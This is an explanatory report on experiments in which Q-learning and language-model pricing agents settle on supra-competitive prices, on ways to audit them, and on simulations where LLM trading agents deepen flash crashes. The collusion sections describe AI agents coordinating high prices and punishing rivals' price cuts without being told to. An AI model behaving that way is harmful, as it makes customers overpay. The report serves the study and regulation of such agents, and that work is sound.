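An auditor can read a smart contract's rule in its code, and could have read the booksellers' multipliers in theirs. Other pricing programs contain no such rule. Some work out what to charge from the profits from earlier prices. Others send a short instruction and recent sales figures to a language model and charge whatever price it returns. In experiments, both kinds have settled on prices well above the competitive level without being told to, which economists call algorithmic collusion.

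"Algorithmic collusion" has a broad and a strict meaning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, apply the term whenever learning algorithms produce prices or profits above the competitive level and no person designed them to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, also require a system of rewards and punishments that makes it unprofitable for any seller to cut its price. High prices alone don't prove that such a system exists, since a program may charge them because it learned badly.

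Competition law mostly targets agreements between sellers. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law in most countries, even if the software ends up coordinating with a rival's.

### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning is a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. Each entry, Q(*s*, *a*), estimates the total profit from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. After every action the program updates one entry:

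new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × best Q(*s*′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new state, and best Q(*s*′) is the highest entry in that state's row. The learning rate α determines how far each update moves the old entry. The discount factor δ determines how much profit earned one period later is worth now.

Calvano and colleagues mostly used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Suppose two sellers both charge $1.78 and each earns $32.30 a period. Continuing like this for ever is worth 32.30 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or $646. One program's entry for cutting its price to $1.61 is slightly higher, at $648, so it tries the cut. It earns $35.50, but the best entry for the new situation is only $620, because in the past the rival has tended to follow with a low price of its own. The updated entry is

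0.85 × 648 + 0.15 × (35.50 + 0.95 × 620) = 644.5

The program now rates the cut below staying at $1.78, although the cut earned more than usual in the period when the program tried it. The formula contains nothing about competitors, punishment or high prices.

A program learns about a price only by charging it, so it must sometimes try prices that look bad. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, the programs chose every price at random at first, then chose at random less and less often.

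### Two sellers that learn from scratch

Their simulated market had two sellers with similar products that cost $1 each to supply. In every period both chose one of 15 prices at the same time. For 100 potential customers, the number who buy from seller 1 is

*q*₁ = 100 × *e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) ÷ [*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices. A seller that raises its price gradually loses customers, some to its rival and some who then buy nothing. The programs did not have this formula. Each observed its own profit and both prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible states and a table of 3,375 entries.

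The formula implies these profits per period:

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| $1.78 | $1.78 | $32.30 | $32.30 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| $1.61 | $1.78 | $35.50 | $23.00 |

When both sellers charge $1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing only its own price, so economists use $1.47 as the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92. If both sellers charged the same price somewhere between $1.47 and $1.92, each could gain in the short run by undercutting the other.

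The study measures collusion by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain, Δ, is 0 per cent when sellers earn competitive profits and 100 per cent when they earn monopoly profits. If both sellers charge $1.78, Δ is about 87 per cent. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, and the average Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent for every combination. In their main example, Δ averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 sessions.

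To find out why neither program undercut the other, researchers waited until prices had settled, then forced only one program to cut its price for a single period. Where both had been charging $1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly $1.54. It did so whether the forced cut was 4 cents or 35 cents. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the seller forced to cut its price lost more in later profits than it gained immediately.

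The reply to the 4-cent cut is the best evidence of punishment. A seller interested only in the next period's profit would have no reason to drop its price by six times as much. Two control experiments also support this interpretation. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, priced almost competitively. When δ was 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the gain fell to 16 per cent.

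The pricing programs took a long time to settle on their strategies. Calvano and colleagues treated a session as settled once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years for sellers that change their prices every five minutes.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. Pricing programs can use the same data to track competitors' prices. Trade publications suggest that self-learning pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017.

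No public record lists the stations that bought the pricing algorithm. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Clark and Ershov, two of the four authors, explain that the team tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. For each station, they found the week when each measure changed most sharply, and they counted the station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

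Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. The study therefore used an instrumental variable, as did the research on smart contract audits. The instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, on the theory that some head offices helped their stations pay for it.

Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by roughly 15 per cent on average, but margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the algorithms. They then rose by almost 40 per cent compared with places where no station had.

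An earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in places with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted a pricing algorithm. When both did, margins rose by about 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents a litre, though the rise began only about a year later. Each station also became more likely to match the other's price cuts at once, but not its price increases. A station has little reason to cut its price if it expects its rival to match every cut immediately.

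The year's delay is consistent with programs that learn slowly, though other things can change in a year too. The study's main weakness is that nobody observed the software, so it had to infer adoption from pricing behaviour. An earlier draft used three measures of that behaviour instead of four, classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, and estimated an average rise in margins of 9 per cent. The average effect evidently depends on how one identifies adopters, but the estimated effect where every station adopts hardly changed between the two versions.

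It is also unclear whether neighbouring stations bought from the same supplier. If they did, the supplier's program might have used data from all of them to coordinate their prices. That would be a different problem from separate programs learning to coordinate. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to settle this. They say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

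### Two prompts for a language model

Fish and colleagues tested language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built. Their paper first appeared in January 2024, and the August 2026 version adds tests of a newer model. The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor.

In each period, the model received the unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, the results of the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written for itself one period earlier. It then wrote its reasoning, updated its notes and chose a price. The two sellers could not communicate, and neither model was told that its competitor was a computer.

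The researchers compared two prompts that made long-run profit the top priority and asked for many different pricing strategies. One, here called the profitability prompt, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the sales prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

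Each prompt had 21 runs of 300 periods. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both prompts. The profitability prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. Under the sales prompt, the average price was $1.69 and the average profit was $28.62, a profit gain of about 55 per cent.

The sales prompt did not give the model information it otherwise lacked. When Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, GPT-4 answered yes in all 20 trials under each prompt. Changes in wording also did not always have the expected effect. In economic theory, sellers who care less about the future collude less, so the researchers changed the sales prompt to say that earlier profits are better than later ones. The average price stayed at about $1.69, and price wars came up more often in the model's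 plans.

In February 2026 they repeated the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit gain was about 43 per cent. These results are less collusive than GPT-4's, but still far from competitive.

### Did the models fear a price war?

A possible explanation is that the models were avoiding price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of these were about avoiding one. About 60 per cent came from plans written under the profitability prompt.

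A model's written plan may not be the reason for its actions. To test this, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 3.9 cents on average, or about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount, so the plans do affect prices. The size of the effect suggests that planning to avoid price wars explains only part of the gap between the observed prices and competitive ones.

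The researchers also checked how sellers responded to each other's prices. Under the profitability prompt, a seller whose rival had cut its price by 10 cents charged about 1 cent less in the next period. Under the sales prompt, the seller's price fell by a fifth of a cent, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments.

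But it is weak evidence of punishment. The demand formula implies that a seller with no intention of punishing anyone would still respond to a 10-cent cut by charging about 4 cents less, because that is the most profitable reply. The Q-learning programs responded far more sharply to a 4-cent cut. The case that GPT-4 colluded is therefore strong only for the broad sense of collusion.

Prompts also affected profits in auctions. Two models repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same known amount to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. In the competitive outcome, both bid the full value and earn nothing. Each bidder earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value per auction when the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when it included a reminder that higher bids win more often. If both had bid almost nothing and won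 half the time, each would have earned 50 per cent, so even the first prompt led to only partial collusion.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had models choose quantities instead of prices for two firms that could each make two products. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up making only one product. Neither went back to the product it had dropped, although doing so would have temporarily raised its profit.

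### Different models in one market

In these experiments, all the sellers in a market used the same model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) varied the combination of models used by four sellers in a market. Lee used the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum and a shortened form of the profitability prompt. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods.

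| Model used by all four sellers | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

The GPT sellers remained profitable despite competing with each other. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where too many customers stopped buying, and never settled.

Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than one would expect from their models' separate results, and markets with Claude were less collusive than expected. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling.

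Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets, because those two priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. These are small, cheap models, and the larger ones that companies might prefer could behave differently. But the results suggest that a market's prices are hard to predict from testing each model on its own.

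### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three ways to lower prices in the two-seller market, using DeepSeek-V3.1. One was a sentence in the prompt warning that someone was monitoring the market. Another was a financial penalty that grew when prices stayed above the competitive level. The sellers did not know how the penalty worked and saw only their reduced profits. The last was a third seller, which charged random prices centred on the old competitive price.

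Garra's index works like the profit gain but uses prices instead of profits, so its values are not directly comparable with the profit gains above. A negative value means prices are below the competitive level.

| Measure | Profitability prompt | Sales prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

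The warning helped, but six of the seven runs with the profitability prompt still ended with prices above the competitive level. Lee describes a separate study of quantity-setting models, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but forbidding it in the prompt did not. In both studies, changing what sellers earn worked better than changing their instructions.

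These numbers are rough because they come from one model and only seven runs for each combination. The third seller also took customers from the other two, so its effect combines ordinary competition with any disruption of their coordination. A regulator can't easily supply a new competitor, and it isn't obvious that it should aim for prices below the competitive level. A penalty seems more practical, but the regulator would have to know the competitive price, which is much easier to calculate in a simulation than for a real petrol station.

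### What an auditor can read

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could ban pricing rules that make collusion more likely, since an algorithm's rules, unlike a person's, are "directly specified in the code". The code does specify the pricing rules of a program with fixed multipliers, but not those of the programs in these experiments.

| Program | What an auditor can read | What else decides the price |
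|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, before launch | A standard formula and a few settings | Everything it will learn |
| Q-learning, after training | A table of 3,375 numbers | The rival's table |
| Petrol-station software | The learning method, if the supplier discloses it | Learned parameters and rivals' software |
| Language model | The prompt, the notes and past prices | The model's parameters and rivals' prices |

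The code of a Q-learning pricing program would look much the same if its owner had no competitors. An auditor could still learn something from the settings. Calvano and colleagues found nearly competitive prices when the programs had no memory of past prices, and only small profit gains when they put little weight on future profits. But a sensible owner would want a program to watch competitors and plan ahead anyway, so finding both in the code gives little reason to suspect collusion.

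The trained table is more informative. The auditor can look up the highest entry for each of the 225 states to learn what the program would charge. No one can do that with a large neural network. But what the table implies about competition depends on the other seller. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. The programs then learned to coordinate again in less than a tenth of the time it first took. An auditor who briefly tested one against an unfamiliar rival might have concluded that it was fairly competitive.

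The language model's prompt is in plain English, but reading it closely does not help much to predict its pricing. A compliance lawyer would probably have approved both prompts, and might have preferred the profitability prompt because it contains nothing about risky or aggressive pricing. An audit of the prompt would also go out of date when the owner switched models, since the same sales prompt led to prices above the competitive level with GPT-4 and below it with DeepSeek-V3.1.

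Searching the notes for incriminating phrases would turn up little, since fewer than 0.3 per cent of the sentences mentioned a price war. Asking the model is not enough either, because the answer was no when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

### Testing how a program responds

If the code does not reveal how a program will respond to a price cut, one can cut the price and observe the response. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities who suspect collusion should demand the program and test it in a close copy of the market. Clark and Ershov suggest testing before launch, and would flag a program that punishes price cuts in order to keep prices high. Both papers draw on 2018 work by Joseph Harrington, who defines collusion by its system of rewards and punishments and looks for it in the pricing rules themselves.

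A response test can detect behaviour that nobody wrote down, whether it comes from a table or a language model. Testers can also repeat the test from exactly the same starting point, as in the experiment with replaced plans, which they could not do with a human manager.

A Q-learning program tested before launch has not yet learned to punish rivals, and margins at German petrol stations took about a year to rise. The tester therefore has to use the program as it stands after months of trading, and either stop it from learning during the test or allow for the changes. The re-matching experiment suggests that the tester also needs the rivals' actual programs, or a good imitation of them. Testing a language model takes many trials because its answers to the same question vary, and they may also depend on the price history in the prompt.

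A tester also has to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since any sensible seller may lower its price when a rival does. In the simulated market, the tester can calculate the most profitable response to a rival's price cut and check whether the algorithm lowers its price further than that. In a real market, the tester would have to estimate the most profitable response.

### Measuring regret from market data

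Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed a different audit, which uses market data to measure a seller's regret. Regret is the extra profit the seller could have earned by charging other prices while its rivals' prices stayed as they were.

Suppose both sellers charge $1.78 in every period and each earns $32.30 a period. If one had charged $1.61 while its rival stayed at $1.78, it would have earned $35.50. The difference of $3.20 a period, or about 10 per cent of its profit, is its regret. Regret is about 22 per cent of profit when both charge the monopoly price, and zero when both charge the competitive price.

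Like any backtest, this calculation leaves out how the rival would have reacted. That omission is useful here, because a seller that keeps its price high only because it fears a reaction could have earned more by charging less against the rival's recorded prices.

An auditor can measure regret without seeing any code, prompt or table, but needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. If both programs have charged $1.78 for months, their records contain almost no information about sales at other prices, so someone would have to vary the prices deliberately or use estimates from elsewhere.

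A high regret figure does not prove collusion. Lee's GPT sellers would have scored high on regret because their prices drifted too high to be profitable, yet they gained nothing from those prices. A regulator might still want to know about them because their customers overpaid, but punishing them as a cartel would be odd.

### High prices without threats

Both audits look for sellers that forgo price cuts that would be profitable in the short run, or that punish rivals for such cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024) shows that high prices can arise without any threat of punishment.

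For example, suppose that in the same two-seller market, seller 2's program always charges the most profitable price given seller 1's price and never punishes anyone. Seller 1 knows this and picks one fixed price. Its best choice is about $1.64, and seller 2 then charges $1.54. Both prices are above the competitive price of $1.47. Seller 1 earns about $23.70 and seller 2 about $29.30, compared with $22.29 each under competition.

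A response test would find nothing to object to. Seller 1 does not react to price cuts at all, and seller 2 reacts only as far as its own short-run profit requires. A regret audit does little better:

| Prices (seller 1, seller 2) | Seller 1's regret | Seller 2's regret |
|---|---|---|
| $1.47, $1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| $1.64, $1.54 | 7% | 0% |
| $1.78, $1.78 | 10% | 10% |
| $1.92, $1.92 | 22% | 22% |

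Seller 2 has no regret because it always picks the best reply. Seller 1 has some regret, since it would earn more at about $1.50 if seller 2's price stayed at $1.54. An auditor who allowed an 8 per cent margin for honest mistakes would clear both, but would flag two sellers who each charged $1.78.

Lee's mixed markets partly resembled this example. Gemini kept its price up and mostly ignored undercutting, while its rivals priced slightly lower and earned more. A penalty for leading prices up would fall on one of the sellers that gained least, and it is not obvious that Gemini's rivals did anything wrong by charging less.

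There may be no single audit that fits every case. A response test is the right tool for finding punishment, and measuring regret is useful when an authority has sales data but no access to the programs. Neither method can show that prices are competitive. An authority that mainly cares about what customers pay would have to measure prices and margins directly, as the petrol-station study did.

### Slow learning, simple markets and few sellers

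Sceptics doubt that pricing algorithms often learn to keep prices high outside the laboratory. Their best argument against Q-learning is that it takes too long to train. No company would let a program set prices largely at random for years, and market conditions would change before it finished training. Fish and colleagues add that competitors can easily exploit Q-learning programs.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that companies can train programs in simulations first. In the re-matching experiment, most of the coordination disappeared with a new partner, which counts against simulated training, although relearning was much faster. Calvano and colleagues also point out that millions of interactions can happen within days in financial markets, but they don't claim that their results carry over to such markets, where supply and demand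 work differently.

The argument that pricing algorithms learn too slowly to raise prices in real markets largely fails for language models, because they are already trained. GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing.

Lee cites papers by den Boer and colleagues and by Abada and Lambin which argue that Q-learning programs charge high prices because they have not experimented enough to find something better. The control experiments without memory are one answer to this argument. Calvano and colleagues also calculated how much each trained program could gain by switching to the best possible strategy against its rival. In their main example, both programs were already using such a strategy in about half the sessions, and the average loss from not switching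 was only 0.2 per cent of profits. That seems a good answer for this market, where the programs had a small table and a great deal of time to learn.

The simulated markets are simple, since each seller has one product, demand follows a formula, and nobody runs out of stock. Adding complications reduced collusion without ending it. Random changes in demand lowered the Q-learning programs' profit gain from 85 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. When another seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60 per cent, and many price cuts became profitable. Real markets have all these complications at once, but Calvano and colleagues tested them only one at a time. The German study is the best evidence against this objection, since it found higher margins in real markets, but petrol is an unusually simple product with unusually public prices.

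More sellers also make coordination harder. The Q-learning programs' profit gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. In Lee's market, a seller that charged $1.50 while its three rivals stayed at the monopoly price would raise its own profit by about 70 per cent. Four copies of Claude still reached a profit gain of 79 per cent, so some models can coordinate even with four sellers. The petrol-station result for full adoption comes from places with two or three stations, and none of these experiments had more than four sellers, so we can infer little from this evidence about an online marketplace with dozens.

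## Hundreds of language-model traders in a simulated market

None of the pricing experiments had more than four sellers. Far more language-model agents could trade shares, and many of them may read the same news and hold the same stock. Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that such agents could worsen price swings if they reacted in unison.

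In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied this risk by first auditing the published code of trading agents. They then measured how three language models trade and put hundreds of agents that trade the same way into a simulated market.

### Fifteen designs and seven code releases

The audit began with 15 academic designs for trading agents. Ten divide the work among several language-model "roles", such as analysts and a risk manager, which exchange messages before the agent trades. Two people used a fixed list of features to give each published paper full, partial or no credit on nine protections, and they agreed on 126 of the 135 ratings. No design earned full credit for being able to stop quickly in a crash, limiting its losses or checking its news.

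Seven designs had an official code release. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, read each release in three separate runs without executing the code. It recorded whether each of 33 features was present, partly present or absent, and cited the file and line. A script then turned these labels into the same nine ratings for each design. The three runs agreed on 56 of the 63 ratings.

The code's rating matched the paper's on 39 of the 63 ratings, was better on 21 and was worse on three. Ten of the improvements occurred because no release contains code for sending an order to a broker. That protection disappears as soon as a user connects the program to a brokerage account.

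The more worrying finding was that several safeguards existed only on paper or did nothing:

| Release | Safeguard | Its state in the code |
|---|---|---|
| QuantAgent | A risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss | Both missing |
| ContestTrade | A contest that ranks competing agents | The main program never calls it |
| FinMem | A cautious mode for bad periods | Switched off in the released prompt |
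| FinAgent | A trading strategy with a stop-loss | The main program never calls it |
| TradingAgents | A stop-loss figure in each report | The model fills it in, but nothing enforces it |

Unlike Knight Capital's unused code, which could still trade, the unused code here was supposed to prevent losses. A user who had read only the paper would have assumed it was working.

None of the seven releases enforces a loss limit or a position limit outside the language model. An auditor can verify a limit written in ordinary code, but a model may exceed one that appears only in its prompt. These are research prototypes that cannot send orders, so the lack of limits is less surprising. A broker or a careful user might add them.

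The auditing model had also seen the ratings from the papers, which could have influenced its own. If partly present features count as absent, the paper and code ratings match in only 31 cases. The findings that safeguards are missing are more reliable than the totals, because a second model checked each one reported in the study's main text against the source code and confirmed it.

An audit like this takes little effort and is clearly worth doing. It could not establish how an agent would react to a falling price, because that decision depends on the language model, whose parameters are not in the release.

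### What three models did with 300 shares

Wang and Saxena therefore asked three models to choose whether to buy, sell or hold: gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each received a snapshot of the market listing recent prices, a holding of 300 shares and the profit or loss on them so far.

Each snapshot paired one of three well-known shares with one of nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6 to +6 per cent. The agent either had just bought its shares or was already losing 3 per cent on them. Half the snapshots also contained a false, unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered each of the 108 snapshots three times. The three shares count as repeats of the same situation, so each model gave nine answers in each of 36 situations.

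When shown the false headline, Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case. They nearly always sold the entire holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek still sold in eight of nine cases when the price had fallen 6 per cent and the holding was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if its holding was already losing money.

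The exact wording of the headline mattered little. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the news was a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation, and when a prompt in the style of the multi-role designs replaced the original.

The models responded less uniformly to four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold every time in response to a fake press release from 2000 about Emulex, a technology company. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold in response to a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, while Luna usually held and replied that the report needed confirmation.

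Gemini's answers to that tweet also show how a test on past events can mislead. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in 28 per cent of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96 per cent. A tester who used only the original wording would have thought Gemini was cautious, when it was probably remembering the event.

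### The rules of the simulated market

The market has one share, whose true value stays at $100, and runs for one hour in steps of one second. Each second,

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random movement

where λ is the price impact of one share. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise to five times that when prices have been volatile over the past minute, because buyers tend to withdraw from a volatile market.

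Value traders pull the price back towards the true value of $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above. At $99, their buying raises the price by about 3 cents in the next second. If someone sells 200 shares a second for several minutes, the price falls to $97.50, which is $2.50 (200 ÷ 80) below the true value, because at that price the value traders also buy 200 shares a second.

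Each agent manages 300 shares and makes one decision every 240 seconds, starting at a different time from the others. Wang and Saxena chose this interval because TradingAgents, the most popular of the audited designs, took more than 240 seconds per decision even in its fastest configuration. Each agent buys or sells with the model's probabilities from the snapshots, and the simulation interpolates for situations between two snapshots.

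At minute ten, one of three shocks begins:

| Shock | What happens | Fall without any agents |
|---|---|---|
| False headline | The SEC report reaches about 14 in 15 agents | 0.1% |
| Sell program | Someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | Someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% |

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall in price to at least 5 per cent below the true value. They ran each combination 50 times with different random movements.

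### How many agents make a crash

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false headline caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 30 per cent with 150 agents, 92 per cent with 200 and 100 per cent with 300. Results for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these. The agents' code and prompts were the same throughout, so an auditor who examined a single agent could not have known whether the market would crash.

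The 200 agents can cause a crash because each one sells all its shares at once. One such sale moves the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one, so a few sales close together can lower the price much more than the average rate of selling would. The agents hold 60,000 shares in total, half as many as the sell program sold without causing a crash. If they sold those shares evenly over 240 seconds, the price would fall by only about 3 per cent.

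The same models also caused crashes without any false news. In the sell program, DeepSeek agents began to sell once they were losing money, which lowered the price further and led more of them to sell. This feedback loop turned the 2.6 per cent fall into a flash crash in 32 per cent of runs with 200 agents and in 94 per cent with 300. Gemini agents bought some of the shares on offer, so it took 600 of them to cause a crash in 58 per cent of runs. Luna agents had no effect because they did not trade on prices alone.

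In the outside crash, which was about as large as the 2010 crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the average fall from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent, and 800 deepened it to 23.7 per cent. No attacker took part and no agent malfunctioned. The agents' owners bore much of the cost. With 400 agents, they ended the hour 6.9 per cent worse off than if they had kept their shares.

When the 400 agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price drop was larger, at 35.9 per cent, because they sold more while the price was still falling.

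### Halts, limits and a second source

Wang and Saxena then added three controls that the audited designs lacked. A rule-based halt blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, without waiting for the language model. Hard limits cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 per cent. Source confirmation prevents an agent from acting on a headline that no second source supports. Wang and Saxena also tested limit-up limit-down, the price bands and pauses that US exchanges adopted after 2010.

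The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Control | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source confirmation | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Rule-based halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
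| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange bands and pauses only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Source confirmation is fully effective against the headline but does nothing about falling prices. It also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for a random half of the 400, the market still crashed in 88 per cent of runs. Checking only the sender would probably have let through all four of the real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release service.

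The hard limits keep agents from deepening the outside crash, because an agent stops trading before its sale can add to the fall. They work less well against the headline, because most agents sell before they have lost anything.

The rule-based halt did best overall, partly because it is very sensitive. A fall of about 15 cents triggers it, according to a rough calculation from the simulation's settings, so one or two agents' sales can set it off. Even with no shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A looser trigger reduced these false alarms and still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

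The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, slowly enough for the band to move down with the price. In the outside crash, the pause started about twice per run and removed roughly half of the extra fall. Wang and Saxena used the 5 per cent band for large companies, although they describe their simulated share as thinly traded. Many thinly traded shares have wider bands, which would trigger a pause even less often.

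Wang and Saxena tested whether a halt traps investors in a falling share when the bad news is true by lowering the share's true value by 8 per cent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10 per cent below even the new value, and their owners lost 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points more than investors who held on. With the halt and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1 per cent of the new value. This is good evidence against the concern when news lowers the value once, but weaker evidence when a company's value keeps falling for days and an investor who could not sell might lose a great deal.

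In the comparison, every agent also gets the same control at the same time. If only some brokers installed a halt, their customers' agents would stop while the others kept selling, and the price might still crash.

### Why automatic selling made crashes worse

A stop-loss looks much like the hard loss limit. Both trigger when an agent has lost 3 per cent, and both are a few lines of ordinary code that an auditor could verify. But the hard limit stops the agent from trading, while the stop-loss sells its shares.

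In the simulation, the price fell by more than half in 400 of the 450 runs with a stop-loss. For example, an agent that bought at $100 sells when the price reaches $97, and its sale lowers the price by at least 12 cents. Agents that paid slightly less for their shares then reach their own 3 per cent loss and sell too, which lowers the price further and triggers more sales. Value traders cannot buy fast enough to offset these sales. Even when the price is $10 below the true value, they buy only 800 shares a second, which is less than the combined holdings of three agents.

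The rule-based halt did not solve this, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the halt and stop-loss orders in place, the outside crash turned into a collapse in all 150 runs.

The price rule accounts for much of the collapse's size. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, the formula would lower the price by $48 even in its calmest state, however far it had already fallen. On a real US exchange, price bands would interrupt the fall long before it reached 50 per cent. The direction of the effect is much more credible than its size, since the 2010 crash also involved chains of stop orders and the exchange's Stop Logic existed to interrupt them.

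### Depth, identical agents and nine answers

Wang and Saxena changed one setting at a time to see which results survived. These are some of the runs with DeepSeek agents:

| Change | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Outside crash, without agents → with 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 93% | 100% | 9.2% → 17.3% |
| Twice the value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% → 8.6% |
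| Half the price impact | 13% | 100% | 9.3% → 15.7% |
| Impact does not rise with volatility | 0% | 100% | 9.2% → 13.4% |
| Decision cycles vary from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2% → 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 9.2% → 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 9.2% → 14.1% |

(The 93 per cent differs slightly from the earlier 92 because these checks used fewer runs.)

The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on market depth, so a figure such as 200 agents can't be interpreted without it. In a market ten times deeper, 2,000 agents caused few crashes, but 3,000 caused one almost every time. The sell program led to a crash only in a thin market. With twice as many value traders, 400 agents deepened the price fall only from 1.3 to 2.2 per cent.

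The value traders may also be too reliable. They always know the true value, never run out of money and buy more the further the price falls, whereas real buyers withdrew in 2010. With half as many value traders, the outside crash reached 18.4 per cent without agents and 31.6 per cent with 400 agents. So the simulation could overstate the danger for a large company's shares but understate it for a market in which buyers have withdrawn.

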